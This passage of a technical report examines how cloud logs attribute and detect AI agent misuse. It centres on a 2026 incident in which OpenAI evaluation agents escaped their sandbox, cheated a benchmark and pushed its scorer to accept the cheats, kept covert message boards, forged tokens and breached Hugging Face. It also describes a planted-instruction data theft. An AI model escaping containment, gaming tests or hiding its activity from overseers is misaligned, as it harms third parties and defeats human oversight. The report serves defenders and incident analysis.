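He also describes a hypothetical agent with separate tokens for HubSpot and Salesforce, two services that hold sales records. The agent reads a planted instruction in HubSpot and sends Salesforce data to an outside address. Each service's log would show a routine read. Only someone with the agent's own record of its run could see that the first read led to the second.

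### What suppliers and customers can each see

Qubole, which processes data for other companies, had permission to assume roles in its customers' AWS accounts. Playtech.ro's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii*, which summarises findings by the security company Wiz, reports that attackers took over two Qubole identities and entered dozens of customers' accounts between 14 and 26 October 2026. Some customers no longer used these roles but had never removed them. The attackers also found and tested AWS keys, Entra application secrets and Okta credentials, any of which they could have used to continue the intrusion at another provider. The article doesn't mention an AI agent.

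When one AWS account requests a role in another, AWS logs the request in both accounts. Qubole's logs could therefore show which customers' accounts the attackers had entered, and each customer's logs could show what they did there. An investigator needs both sets of logs to reconstruct the campaign.

ConnectWise had the same problem after the October attack on its applications. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* says the company warned that it could not determine on its own what had happened in each customer's tenant. Microsoft could count sign-in attempts across tenants because it runs Entra, but probably only the customer knew whether a new administrator, for example, was its own employee. Customers therefore had to examine their own environments. Organisations can pool their evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did after the July 2026 intrusion, but usually only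 after one of them has noticed something.

### Barracuda: one key and about ten cloud accounts

In November 2026 the security company Barracuda described an intrusion in which the attacker changed credentials repeatedly, much as run 13 does. Barracuda's account, *Forty-four hours* (Kjoelen, 2026), says the intrusion began with a cloud access key that the company had given to an AI vendor and left active after the vendor's project ended. Somebody compromised the vendor's development environment in October, which "appears to be" where the attacker found the key.

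The attacker first used the key at 04:33 UTC on 1 November and within minutes was mapping what it could reach. It opened stores of secrets that included AWS keys and Azure service principal secrets. Over the next day, it used one secret to reach a data analytics system, used another it found there to reach source code, and from there reached Kubernetes clusters. Early on 2 November it spent almost four hours collecting more secrets from the company's software build system. Barracuda recorded the last activity at 23:31 that day.

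Kjoelen writes that the attacker touched "about 10 cloud accounts in roughly 44 hours". One customer can have many accounts at a single provider, so this does not mean ten providers. The two timestamps are 42 hours and 58 minutes apart, about an hour less than Kjoelen's figure. The difference hardly matters for judging the attacker's speed, but the timestamps are better for matching these events to another organisation's logs. Cimpanu (2026), in *Hackers accessed Barracuda's cloud*, says the breach lasted almost two days, but he relies on what Barracuda reported, so this is not independent confirmation.

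No single principal appeared throughout the intrusion. Barracuda connected the activity partly through the labels that the attacker's software gave to resources, each consisting of the letter "i" and some digits. These labels worked somewhat like a correlation identifier, though the attacker hadn't intended them to. Together with the order of the attacker's steps and its routines for finding credentials, they matched ARTEX, the AI framework that Storm-0940 had used.

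The matching labels were weak evidence of a single intruder, because anybody using ARTEX might produce similar ones. Kjoelen accepts that the match shows how the attacker worked, not who it was. The credentials are better evidence. If somebody reads a secret in one system and the same secret is then used to enter another, the two events are probably connected, whatever software was involved. A company can only link them if it has a record of who read each secret, and cloud customers may have to switch on that logging themselves.

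The key also did not identify the vendor, because a request made with it would look like any other request from the identity Barracuda had assigned it to. AWS has a newer arrangement in which a vendor gets temporary delegated access, and CloudTrail records the vendor's account number in a field called invokedByDelegate. A customer can then separate a vendor's requests from its own, although an intruder who has taken over the vendor's account would appear under the vendor's number.

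### Which gap each remedy closes

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AWS source identity | Tracing a run through several AWS roles | The value does not reach Google's or Microsoft's records |
| A gateway log | Finding which run made a request | Requests that do not pass through the gateway |
| A common log schema | Searching logs with different formats | Identifiers that a provider never recorded |
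| Shared security signals | Warning other services quickly | Thefts that nobody has noticed |
| Decentralised agent identity | Using one name for an agent everywhere | Ordinary accounts and secrets that an agent or thief can still use |

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) defines common names and categories for security records. An investigator who has converted all three providers' logs to it can search one field for the network origin instead of a different field for each provider. The conversion has to be kept up to date. AWS changed how its central sign-in service identifies users in CloudTrail from 14 July 2025, so a search written for the old fields could have missed later events. Conversion can also lose distinctions. When Azure's monitoring service imports CloudTrail records, it keeps the account that received an event separate from the caller's account, because the two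 can differ when a role is used across accounts. A simpler schema with one "account" field would merge them. No schema could add run 13 to Entra's record of ArchiveIndexer, because Entra never received that information.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework addresses delay by carrying alerts between organisations, including those that the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines. Its usefulness depends on both organisations having the same name for whatever they need to stop. If the broker discovered that planted text had hijacked run 13, it could ask Microsoft to end the session "maria-run-13", but Entra has no session by that name. Disabling ArchiveIndexer would stop run 13, but it would also stop the other nineteen runs.

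A decentralised identity could give an agent one name across providers. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose giving each agent an identifier derived from a public key, which it could present anywhere without depending on one company to issue it. Their framework combines the identifier with a fingerprint of the model, a check on whether the agent's behaviour stays consistent, and a signed delegation from a responsible person.

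They designed it for open markets, such as those where people and automated traders deal with strangers and trust no central party. Their threat model explicitly excludes stolen employee credentials and other threats to a company's internal network. If run 13 had such an identity but still signed in to Entra with ArchiveIndexer's secret, Microsoft's record would be the same as without it. The identity would help only if Microsoft required it, checked it and logged it with each request.

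Providers would also have to agree on which identities to accept. Otsuka and colleagues found that current products for agent identity use incompatible credential formats and represent delegation differently. For now, the company in the example would gain more from enabling the data-access logs, preserving the run's name where AWS and Google allow it, and recording each provider's request identifier at its own gateway.

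## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as an attribution case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For several days afterwards, Hugging Face had a detailed record of an intruder it could not identify, while OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know the agents had attacked another company.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible, since 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents began looking for the answers elsewhere, got onto the internet and concluded that Hugging Face might have them.

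The agents were OpenAI's own and had exceeded their task, but from Hugging Face's perspective they were outside attackers with stolen credentials. OpenAI also says that messages from other agents led some of them away from their assigned goal. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from their peers.

### Valid, shared and forged credentials

Most of the credentials the agents used were genuine. The table is based on OpenAI's report, and its last column lists what the receiving service would normally log.

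| Credential | Where the agents got it | Caller in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account for OpenAI's package service | OpenAI gave it to many workloads | The shared account, not the agent run |
| 14 Hugging Face user tokens | A public dataset that exposed them | The users who owned the tokens |
| A login at a storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | A public archive of leaked text | The customer who owned the login |
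| Hugging Face production credentials | Hugging Face servers that the agents had entered | Hugging Face's own workloads |
| Hugging Face VPN key | Hugging Face's stored secrets | A new machine on the company's VPN |
| Forged tokens | Made with stolen signing keys | Whatever identity the forger chose |

The package service, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory, supplied software packages to the sandboxes. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another on it, and the notes grew into a message board. At first this took no exploit, because the shared account had permission to write files to the service.

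Forged tokens are worse for attribution because a token signed with a stolen key passes the signature check. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used it to make themselves administrators. Having the key therefore did not show which agents were acting, or even which model they were running on.

An agent with one Hugging Face server's temporary credentials could read information about that server, but permissions blocked its requests for secrets. However, a single credential for the company's access management tool let an agent list about 54 Kubernetes destinations.

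*Every credential was a read*, an analysis by the security vendor Delinea, says the agent "never had to defeat an authentication control". That fairly describes most steps inside Hugging Face, but it omits the software flaws that gave the agents access to credentials. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the intrusion better, saying that exposed service credentials enabled most of the attack once the attacker could run code.

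### Four routes that hid the origin

One purpose of OpenAI's network controls was to prevent "insufficient attribution" of a model's network actions. The package service was an approved exception to the isolation. Agents exploited flaws in it to make it fetch outside addresses for them, so the outside site received a request from OpenAI's package service that contained no information about the sandbox or agent run behind it.

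Agents also took over a publicly accessible sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running for another security test, CyberGym. Requests from the sandbox appeared to come from that customer. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents never compromised Modal's own infrastructure, so their activity did not run through Modal's other customers.

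Once inside Hugging Face, the agents controlled compromised servers through one of the company's public datasets. The servers collected commands from the dataset and uploaded results to it, so the traffic controlling the intrusion ran between Hugging Face's servers and its own website. A rule that blocked unfamiliar destinations would have let this traffic through.

The last route was through the VPN. Agents took a VPN key from Hugging Face's stored secrets at 20:18 UTC on 11 July and used it at 22:59 the next day to enrol the sandbox at Modal in the VPN. Less than two hours later, they were downloading private source code over it. Enrolment had made Allowed(o) true in the access formula for a machine that belonged to neither company. The key alone would not have been enough if enrolment had also required attestation that the machine was Hugging Face's.

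### What each company could see

The table below combines OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A dash means that neither document reports anything for that company.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | – |
| 27 June | An alert about a scan of its research network, which staff traced to ExploitGym | – |
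| 5 July | An alert after the package service failed, then signs of an unauthorised administrator | – |
| 11–13 July | – | An intrusion, which it detected by correlating several signals |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | An autonomous agent framework running on an unknown model |
| 17 July | No known connection (it asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected) | An enquiry from a customer |
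| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related requests, which staff traced to ExploitGym | – |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files from a staging account | Two of those credentials already replaced, and the same account and an OpenAI hostname in its own investigation |

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff correctly attributed the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation. They found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run, although they did not know what the agents would do next.

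On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken control of the package service. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Incident response leaders did not realise how significant the message board was, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

OpenAI had meanwhile removed the shared credential from new workloads, which took away the agents' easiest way in but did not give the service a way to identify them. The agents built a second message board by writing messages into folder names, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that they did so without logging in. An anonymous request contains even less information about its sender than one from a shared account.

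Activity against OpenAI's own systems triggered the 19 July alert. OpenAI says this activity was not part of the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. The alert linked the two investigations only because responders then followed a trail of older files.

### The match on 20 July

The files led responders to one customer's account at Organization 1, where agents had stored stolen credentials and attack tools. Some of the credentials belonged to Hugging Face, so OpenAI asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder in its own systems had taken them. It also reported that its investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's package service and the same Organization 1 account.

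The replaced credentials were weak evidence on their own, because two unrelated intruders can steal the same secret, or one can find it where the other left it. The second was a real possibility here. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an analysis by a security firm, describes two public Hugging Face repositories where agents had stored material from the breach. The firm found 544 files and other objects there and retrieved 510 of them, as anyone else watching the repositories probably could have.

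The hostname connected the intrusion to OpenAI's package service, but not to OpenAI's agents. An attacker might have targeted both companies, or relayed traffic through OpenAI to disguise its origin. The Organization 1 account was no better proof of identity, since its login had leaked publicly and anyone who found it could have used it.

Both investigations found all three clues, which made a coincidence unlikely. But the credentials were in the staging account, so the clues were not independent, and multiplying their odds as in record linkage would overstate the strength of the match. An outsider who had broken into OpenAI's package service and attacked Hugging Face from it could also have left all three.

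Only OpenAI could rule that out, because it had records of what each agent run had done. The clues showed that both companies were probably investigating the same incident, and the records then showed that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Without those records, Hugging Face might have traced the attack as far as OpenAI without learning whether OpenAI was the source or another victim.

### How Hugging Face detected and reconstructed the attack

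Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security data. The company recognised the intrusion from a combination of signals rather than any single event.

Hugging Face's disclosure does not say when the first alert came or when a person first acted on one. It was published on Thursday 16 July and says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also gives 13 July as the day Hugging Face cut off access. OpenAI dates the first leak of data from a production server to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, so the agents probably had access all weekend. The response came too late to protect the production credentials, the test solutions or four private code repositories. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within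 minutes on any day of the week, a sign that such signals had not reliably done so before.

Hugging Face used AI agents to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents took hours instead of the usual days to build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

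Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July. An accompanying replay shows 17,613 actions, in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it recovered the actions from the agent's logs on the outside code sandbox. The security company HiddenLayer says Hugging Face also used its own logs.

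The outside logs mattered a great deal because they recorded what the agents did before entering Hugging Face's production systems, which the company's production logs would not have contained. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 3,779 of these earlier actions for 9 July and 1,135 for 10 July, together 28% of the 17,613 actions Hugging Face recovered. The agents may have taken other actions that never passed through the sandbox and are missing from the reconstruction.

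An investigator can also misread intent from a log of actions. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent marked every destructive request it sent to a cloud service as a dry run, which tells the service to simulate the action without performing it. An investigator who looked only at the names of those actions might have concluded that the intruder was trying to destroy data.

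### Three accounts of the same events

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, examine the agents' behaviour. Redwood Research says they took no payment from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. Each of the three accounts rests on different evidence.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR |
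|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | 9–13 July | May to July | 7–13 July |
| Evidence | Its own logs and those from the outside sandbox | Service logs, preserved files and records of agent runs | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 run transcripts |
| What it measures | About 17,600 actions | A sequence of dated events | About 1,200 agents, of which 700 joined the attack |

Hugging Face referred to "an autonomous AI agent", while METR counted 700 agents. Both descriptions are reasonable given the evidence each had, since many agents sharing tools, credentials and a sandbox would look much like a single intruder to the victim. METR could tell them apart because each transcript covered one agent run and included its reasoning, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* explains. OpenAI could also identify the models. Most of the activity came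 from an unreleased research model, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells.

The accounts also differ about motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, which fits the five solution datasets they reached. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three outside researchers, describes the attack as part of a broader effort. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' messages and reasoning are more direct evidence of purpose than the files they took, although stolen solutions might also have helped the broader effort.

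The two companies' timelines differ on some times. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, citing Hugging Face's timeline, says the agents ran their first recovered root-level command, one with full control of the system, on an outside sandbox at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI gives 11:34 for the first confirmed root access to the Modal sandbox. The companies may have recovered different logs or used different standards for confirmation. An investigator who matched the timelines by clock time alone could place these events more than seven hours apart.

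METR had the best evidence for identifying individual runs, but its inquiry was limited. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and restricted the scope to one week, which excluded the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The researchers had six days on site, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could also redact the report, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

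There was far too much material to read by hand, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as cautioning that they noticed no lies in its analysis but might not have detected one. Hjalmar Wijk of METR told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was also "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. This credulity matters more for establishing motive than for counting participants, because an agent can give a false reason for a request, but the message it posted is still there.

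### What the companies changed

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and introduced stricter admission controls, which decide what may run on its clusters and would make it harder for an intruder to start new programs there. Replacing the credentials did the most to stop anyone from using the stolen copies. Hugging Face announced no new limits on network origins or changes to VPN enrolment in its 16 July disclosure, so it is unclear whether an outside machine with a valid key could still join.

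OpenAI's changes affect network routes more directly. On 20 July it blocked the sandboxes' access to the package service, which it later removed from that environment. It also initially denied all outbound traffic from the sandboxes. Under the new design, high-risk workloads can reach only a controlled cache of internet content. Separate firewalls enforce the limits, and workloads cannot change them. OpenAI is also setting up the same basic monitoring of identities and network activity across its research systems.

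These measures should make another escape harder. They help with attribution only if each request also identifies the run that sent it, and OpenAI's report does not say that every workload now has its own credential.

### Would the current monitors have caught it?

OpenAI has also expanded its use of monitors that check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to bypass security. It says that if the current system had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

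This is OpenAI's own claim, made after it knew what had happened, but it is plausible. The breach began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have had to arrive before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had bypassed the network controls and taken over the sandbox at Modal. OpenAI also found that the models were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the automatic graders.

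But OpenAI had also improved its searches for this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight", and a monitor can do well on an incident its developers have already studied. The report gives no false-alarm rate, which determines how much busy staff can trust each alert. METR did not check the claim, because OpenAI's remedies were outside its inquiry.

Paging staff would not necessarily have stopped the attack either. Staff received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the evaluations went on or soon resumed. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June, staff correctly attributed the alert to an authorised evaluation. The new rule would have helped only if they had understood that the authorisation did not make the activity safe.

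Hugging Face could not have used such a monitor, because the agents' reasoning never left OpenAI's systems. It had to detect the agents from what they did with its accounts and servers.

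## Detecting misuse from behaviour

Most cloud customers, like Hugging Face, have to judge an agent by its requests. Behavioural detection compares those requests with a model of an identity's normal activity, called a baseline, and raises an alert when the two differ enough.

### Turning audit records into features

One record of a deleted bucket reveals little, so a detector groups an identity's records over a period, such as ten minutes or a night, and calculates features from them. The table gives invented values for the StorageCleanup role.

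| Feature | Measure | Usual night | Suspicious night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Requests in the busiest minute | 12 | 190 |
| Novelty | Actions the role has not used in 30 days | 0 | 4 |
| Order | Deletions that follow a check of the bucket's tags | 100% | 35% |
| Resources | Buckets touched that have no "test" tag | 0 | 6 |
| Failures and retries | Requests that fail | 1% | 22%, most of them corrected within a minute |

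The detector must first match each record to an identity. A temporary AWS key lasts for hours, so a baseline for each key would have almost no history. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes tracing access keys and session names back to the account behind them. Its method also shortens each S3 resource to its bucket name. This keeps the number of distinct values manageable, but the detector can't detect when an agent opens an unusual file in a bucket it uses every night.

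The same paper separates requests that AWS refused for lack of permission from requests that were malformed. Refusals suggest that the caller is testing what a credential can do, while malformed requests suggest that it doesn't know the API well. The agent in the five-minute case sent malformed requests and corrected them in about 28 seconds. A script that has run unchanged for a year seldom makes and corrects such errors, though a company's own agent might if it writes its requests while it runs.

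Retries can also show that different software is using an account. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), the number of retries and the delay between them depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. If StorageCleanup has always waited ten seconds before retrying and now waits one, somebody may have changed the harness or copied the credential.

*From Noise to Signal* (2026) gives language models a list of cues for telling machines from people in sign-in activity, including the lack of a daily quiet period, very even intervals and actions too fast for a person. These cues help when software takes over an employee's account, but they don't help detect misuse of StorageCleanup, which is supposed to work at 02:17. They would also cause false alarms at the 31% of organisations in Baron's survey that run agents under a human user's identity.

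### Scoring a departure from the baseline

For a count, the detector can measure how many standard deviations the new value lies from the average. If StorageCleanup deletes 38 buckets on an average night, with a standard deviation of 6, a night with 62 deletions scores:

z = (62 − 38) / 6 = 4

The average a detector uses as its baseline matters as much as its alert threshold. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested detectors on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Baselines that ignored the time of day raised alerts on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 unusual bursts of data copying. Separate hourly baselines, either for each pair of principal and database table or for each data flow, found 29 of 39 large data thefts that the other detectors had missed, and added no false alarms. Canale wrote these baselines after seeing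 what the other detectors had missed, so the result doesn't show how well they would detect unfamiliar attacks.

A detector can also combine many features into one point, z, and ask whether it lies within the normal region for that type of identity. *ProvAgent* (2026) defines the region by a centre μ and a radius R, and flags activity when:

‖z − μ‖ > R

It also flags an identity whose activity looks more like another type's, such as a cleanup role that behaves like a backup service. Because the region describes a type, a new agent identity has a baseline on its first day. That baseline is less precise, though, because an agent can depart far from its own habits and still be normal for its type.

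Weak signals become more useful when a detector adds them up. Canale's system keeps a risk score r for each identity and updates it with each new signal of weight w:

r becomes 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals of 0.5 and 0.4 give a risk of 0.7, at which the system can raise an alert. Risk halves every six hours, so if the second signal comes six hours after the first, the total is only 0.55. A longer half-life would connect events further apart, but also more events that are unrelated. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

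### Why an agent's baseline is less stable

Unlike a fixed program, an agent chooses its steps during each run, and those steps can vary even when the task stays the same. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (2026) describes 400 attack runs, 100 with each of four models, with the prompt, target and surrounding software held constant. GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in its 100 runs. It and one other model reused credentials from one service on another in about half their runs, while the other two never did. Replacing the model behind an agent could therefore change its normal behaviour, even if its task and permissions stay the same. These attack agents had a broad goal, and a cleanup agent with three tools would vary less.

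Variation weakens a baseline by widening the normal range. If the cleanup agent's nightly deletions have a standard deviation of 15 instead of 6, the night with 62 deletions scores only 1.6 and raises no alert.

It also makes novelty commonplace. Canale reduces a signal's strength s according to f, the number of times a day that the rule behind it fires:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Suppose a "first use of this action" signal has a strength of 0.8. In a company that runs only fixed programs, the rule might fire once a day, which gives the signal a weight of 0.73. A second signal of 0.5 raises the risk to 0.86, enough for an alert. If the company then deploys agents and the rule fires 90 times a day, the weight falls to 0.08 and the same two signals give a risk of 0.54. Lowering the weight is sensible because most of those 90 events are harmless, but it also hides any harmful event among them.

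A detector that keeps updating its baseline of normal behaviour gradually accepts an agent that exceeds its task a little more each week. Freezing the baseline avoids this but causes false alerts whenever the agent's model, instructions or tools legitimately change. The agent's operator can start a new baseline when it makes such a change, but the cloud provider doesn't know that the change has happened.

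*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) points out that an agent's objectives and constraints make it more predictable in some respects. The cleanup agent may inspect buckets in any order, but it never has a reason to read stored passwords or create an administrator. Elastic, which sells security software, therefore recommends alerting on outcomes, such as collecting credentials or connecting to an unusual destination, even when an approved agent is responsible.

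### The base-rate calculation

Even a good baseline produces false alarms, and their number depends mainly on how much legitimate activity there is. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

True alerts: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

False alerts: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

Precision: 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

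Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the provider needs about 21 people on eight-hour shifts to find the ten bad sessions. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help. Lowering the false-positive rate does:

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
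| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% |

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes how the base-rate fallacy applies to detecting attacks. People commit the fallacy when they judge an alert by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. Canale cites Axelsson as a reason to measure how many attacks a detector finds within a fixed daily limit on false alarms, set by how many the staff can handle.

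Laboratory tests easily hide the problem. If researchers tried the same detector on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless sessions, it would produce about 990 true alerts and one false alert, a precision of 99.9%. A small test also can't establish a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000. Researchers would need about 300,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

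Requiring two signals can greatly lower the false-positive rate. If two checks each have a 0.1% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag about one in a million legitimate sessions. In practice, errors tend to coincide. For example, a new version of the cleanup agent could use new actions and send more requests on the same night.

In Canale's simulation, behavioural baselines alone found 56% of attacks and raised 317 false alarms a day. A system that combined baselines with rules tuned to the company's normal exceptions, and gave less weight to frequent signals, found 63% with 11 false alarms a day. The simulation had about 35 attacks a day among 200 employees. A real company would expect far fewer, so a much larger share of its alerts would be false.

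### Noisy attack agents and quiet misuse

Microsoft published an analysis of the ARTEX framework on 25 November 2026. According to @IT, Microsoft considers bursts of traffic at machine speed the most reliable sign of ARTEX. The framework's agents try variations of a technique in parallel. When one succeeds, more agents immediately start on the next stage. A log would therefore show many varied requests in a short time, rapid retries, and almost no pause between exploring a system and using what was found there.

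These behavioural signs last longer than technical markers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*, Microsoft observed that attackers change their addresses and client names, but ARTEX does not disguise its behaviour by default. Two default client names, beginning "artex-enrich/" and "norma/", sometimes remain in web requests. Either name is a strong clue that ARTEX was used, but the absence of both doesn't rule it out.

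Since addresses change, a detector should also count requests by principal, which stays the same while an attacker uses one stolen credential. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly recommends rate limits for each account, API token and signed-in session, in guidance published on 24 November and summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The NCSC agrees with Microsoft that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for speed" and touch almost everything they find, but warns that this may change when developers design frameworks for stealth.

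An attack campaign can generate a lot of activity overall but very little at each victim. In the ConnectWise case, the attackers spread a burst of application sign-ins across many customers. Microsoft could see the burst, but a customer with one or two of those sign-ins had no unusual rate to detect. That customer would have had to notice the new address or what the application did next.

Mike Nichols, who runs Elastic's security business, said that when an attacker is behind an installed agent, its activity "looks exactly like the employee who installed it". He was commenting on a report covered in Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in*. In one case from the report, an attacker connected to a Windows computer and used the coding agent Claude Code to prepare tools and reach an outside server over a concealed connection. In another, commands run through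 the ChatGPT application on a Mac read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then opened the user's saved passwords. Elastic's researchers identified both cases, so "exactly" is too strong, but they had evidence from the computers themselves, and a cloud log would have contained much less.

The two views fit different cases. The view shared by Microsoft and the NCSC fits an outsider's agent that uses a stolen credential, provided the attacker runs a fast framework with ordinary settings. Even then, detection depends partly on what the credential is normally used for. According to Infobae, Microsoft warns in its Entra documentation that someone with an application's secret can blend in with that application's normal operations. A backup application that reads thousands of files every night provides better cover than a role that runs three commands.

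Elastic's view fits a hijacked agent. Its two examples involved attackers who already had access to the computer, not text planted in a file, but the cloud log looks similar because the identity, machine and software are all the expected ones. Elastic's view also usually fits an agent that exceeds its task. The mistaken deletion of invoices-archive, for example, is one request among dozens of proper ones. OpenAI's agents were an exception, since they took thousands of actions beyond their task, many against another company.

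Elastic also lists signs of an autonomous agent that Hugging Face's responders noticed in July. The intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled steps with malformed commands, and took routes too inefficient for a person to have chosen. Elastic advises using these signs as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking. They indicate that an agent is at work, and a company that runs its own agents will see some of them every day.

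### What the detection studies measured

Canale's simulation is the most detailed recent test of identity misuse. It produced 415,040 events a day from 35 types of log and included 26 types of attack, among them stolen sessions, misused services and insider abuse. The best methods for each group of attacks found 81% of those involving people but only 58% of those involving non-human identities.

When an event raised suspicion about one identity, the system passed 40% of the signal's weight to others that appeared in the same events. Linking identities this way raised detection from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems, within a limit of ten false alarms a day. The method depends on knowing which records belong together. Real logs often lack links like the one between archive-sync in Google Cloud and ArchiveIndexer in Entra, and without that link, suspicion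 about one would not carry over to the other.

The last stage of the complete system was a language model that reviewed alerts, as Hugging Face's does. Without restrictions, the model removed about 90% of false alarms but also dismissed every alert for 31–44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected. Canale therefore added fixed rules that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. This system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and 57% in a later test on new data. It found 17% of attacks whose types had not been used to tune its rules. Canale also ran the detectors on real sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include known intrusions by a test team. The detectors caught that activity only once within the daily limit.

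In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) address the narrower question of whether a detector can recognise an unapproved agent on a Windows computer. They built 12 simple agents and three "behavioural twins", programs that did the same things but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two rules based only on behaviour found 9 and 10 of the agents, but each also flagged 4 of 9 harmless workloads, including all three twins. A detector that also checked which service a program was contacting found all 12 agents and flagged none of the harmless workloads, though it flagged three AI components that were not agents, such as a program that only queried a model. Zero false alarms on 9 harmless workloads is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 28%. The researchers also scanned each agent seconds after it started, when it was easiest to identify.

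*TraceAegis* and similar systems examine an agent's own record of its steps. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a language model as an auditor on OpenAgentSafety, a collection of safe and unsafe agent runs. The auditor raises an alert if it classifies one action as malicious or three as suspicious. Another version uses rules to decide when to call the auditor, which reduces the calls from about eight per run to fewer than three.

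| Detector | Test data | Detection rate | False positives | Legitimate agents included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canale, baselines alone | Simulated company | 56% | 317 a day | None listed |
| Canale, complete system | Simulated company | 61% | 5.8 a day | None listed |
| Canale and Soulis, behaviour rules | 12 agents, 9 harmless workloads | 75% and 83% | 4 of 9 workloads | No, every agent was a target |
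| *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, full audit | OpenAgentSafety | 81.5% | 11.8% of safe runs | Yes |
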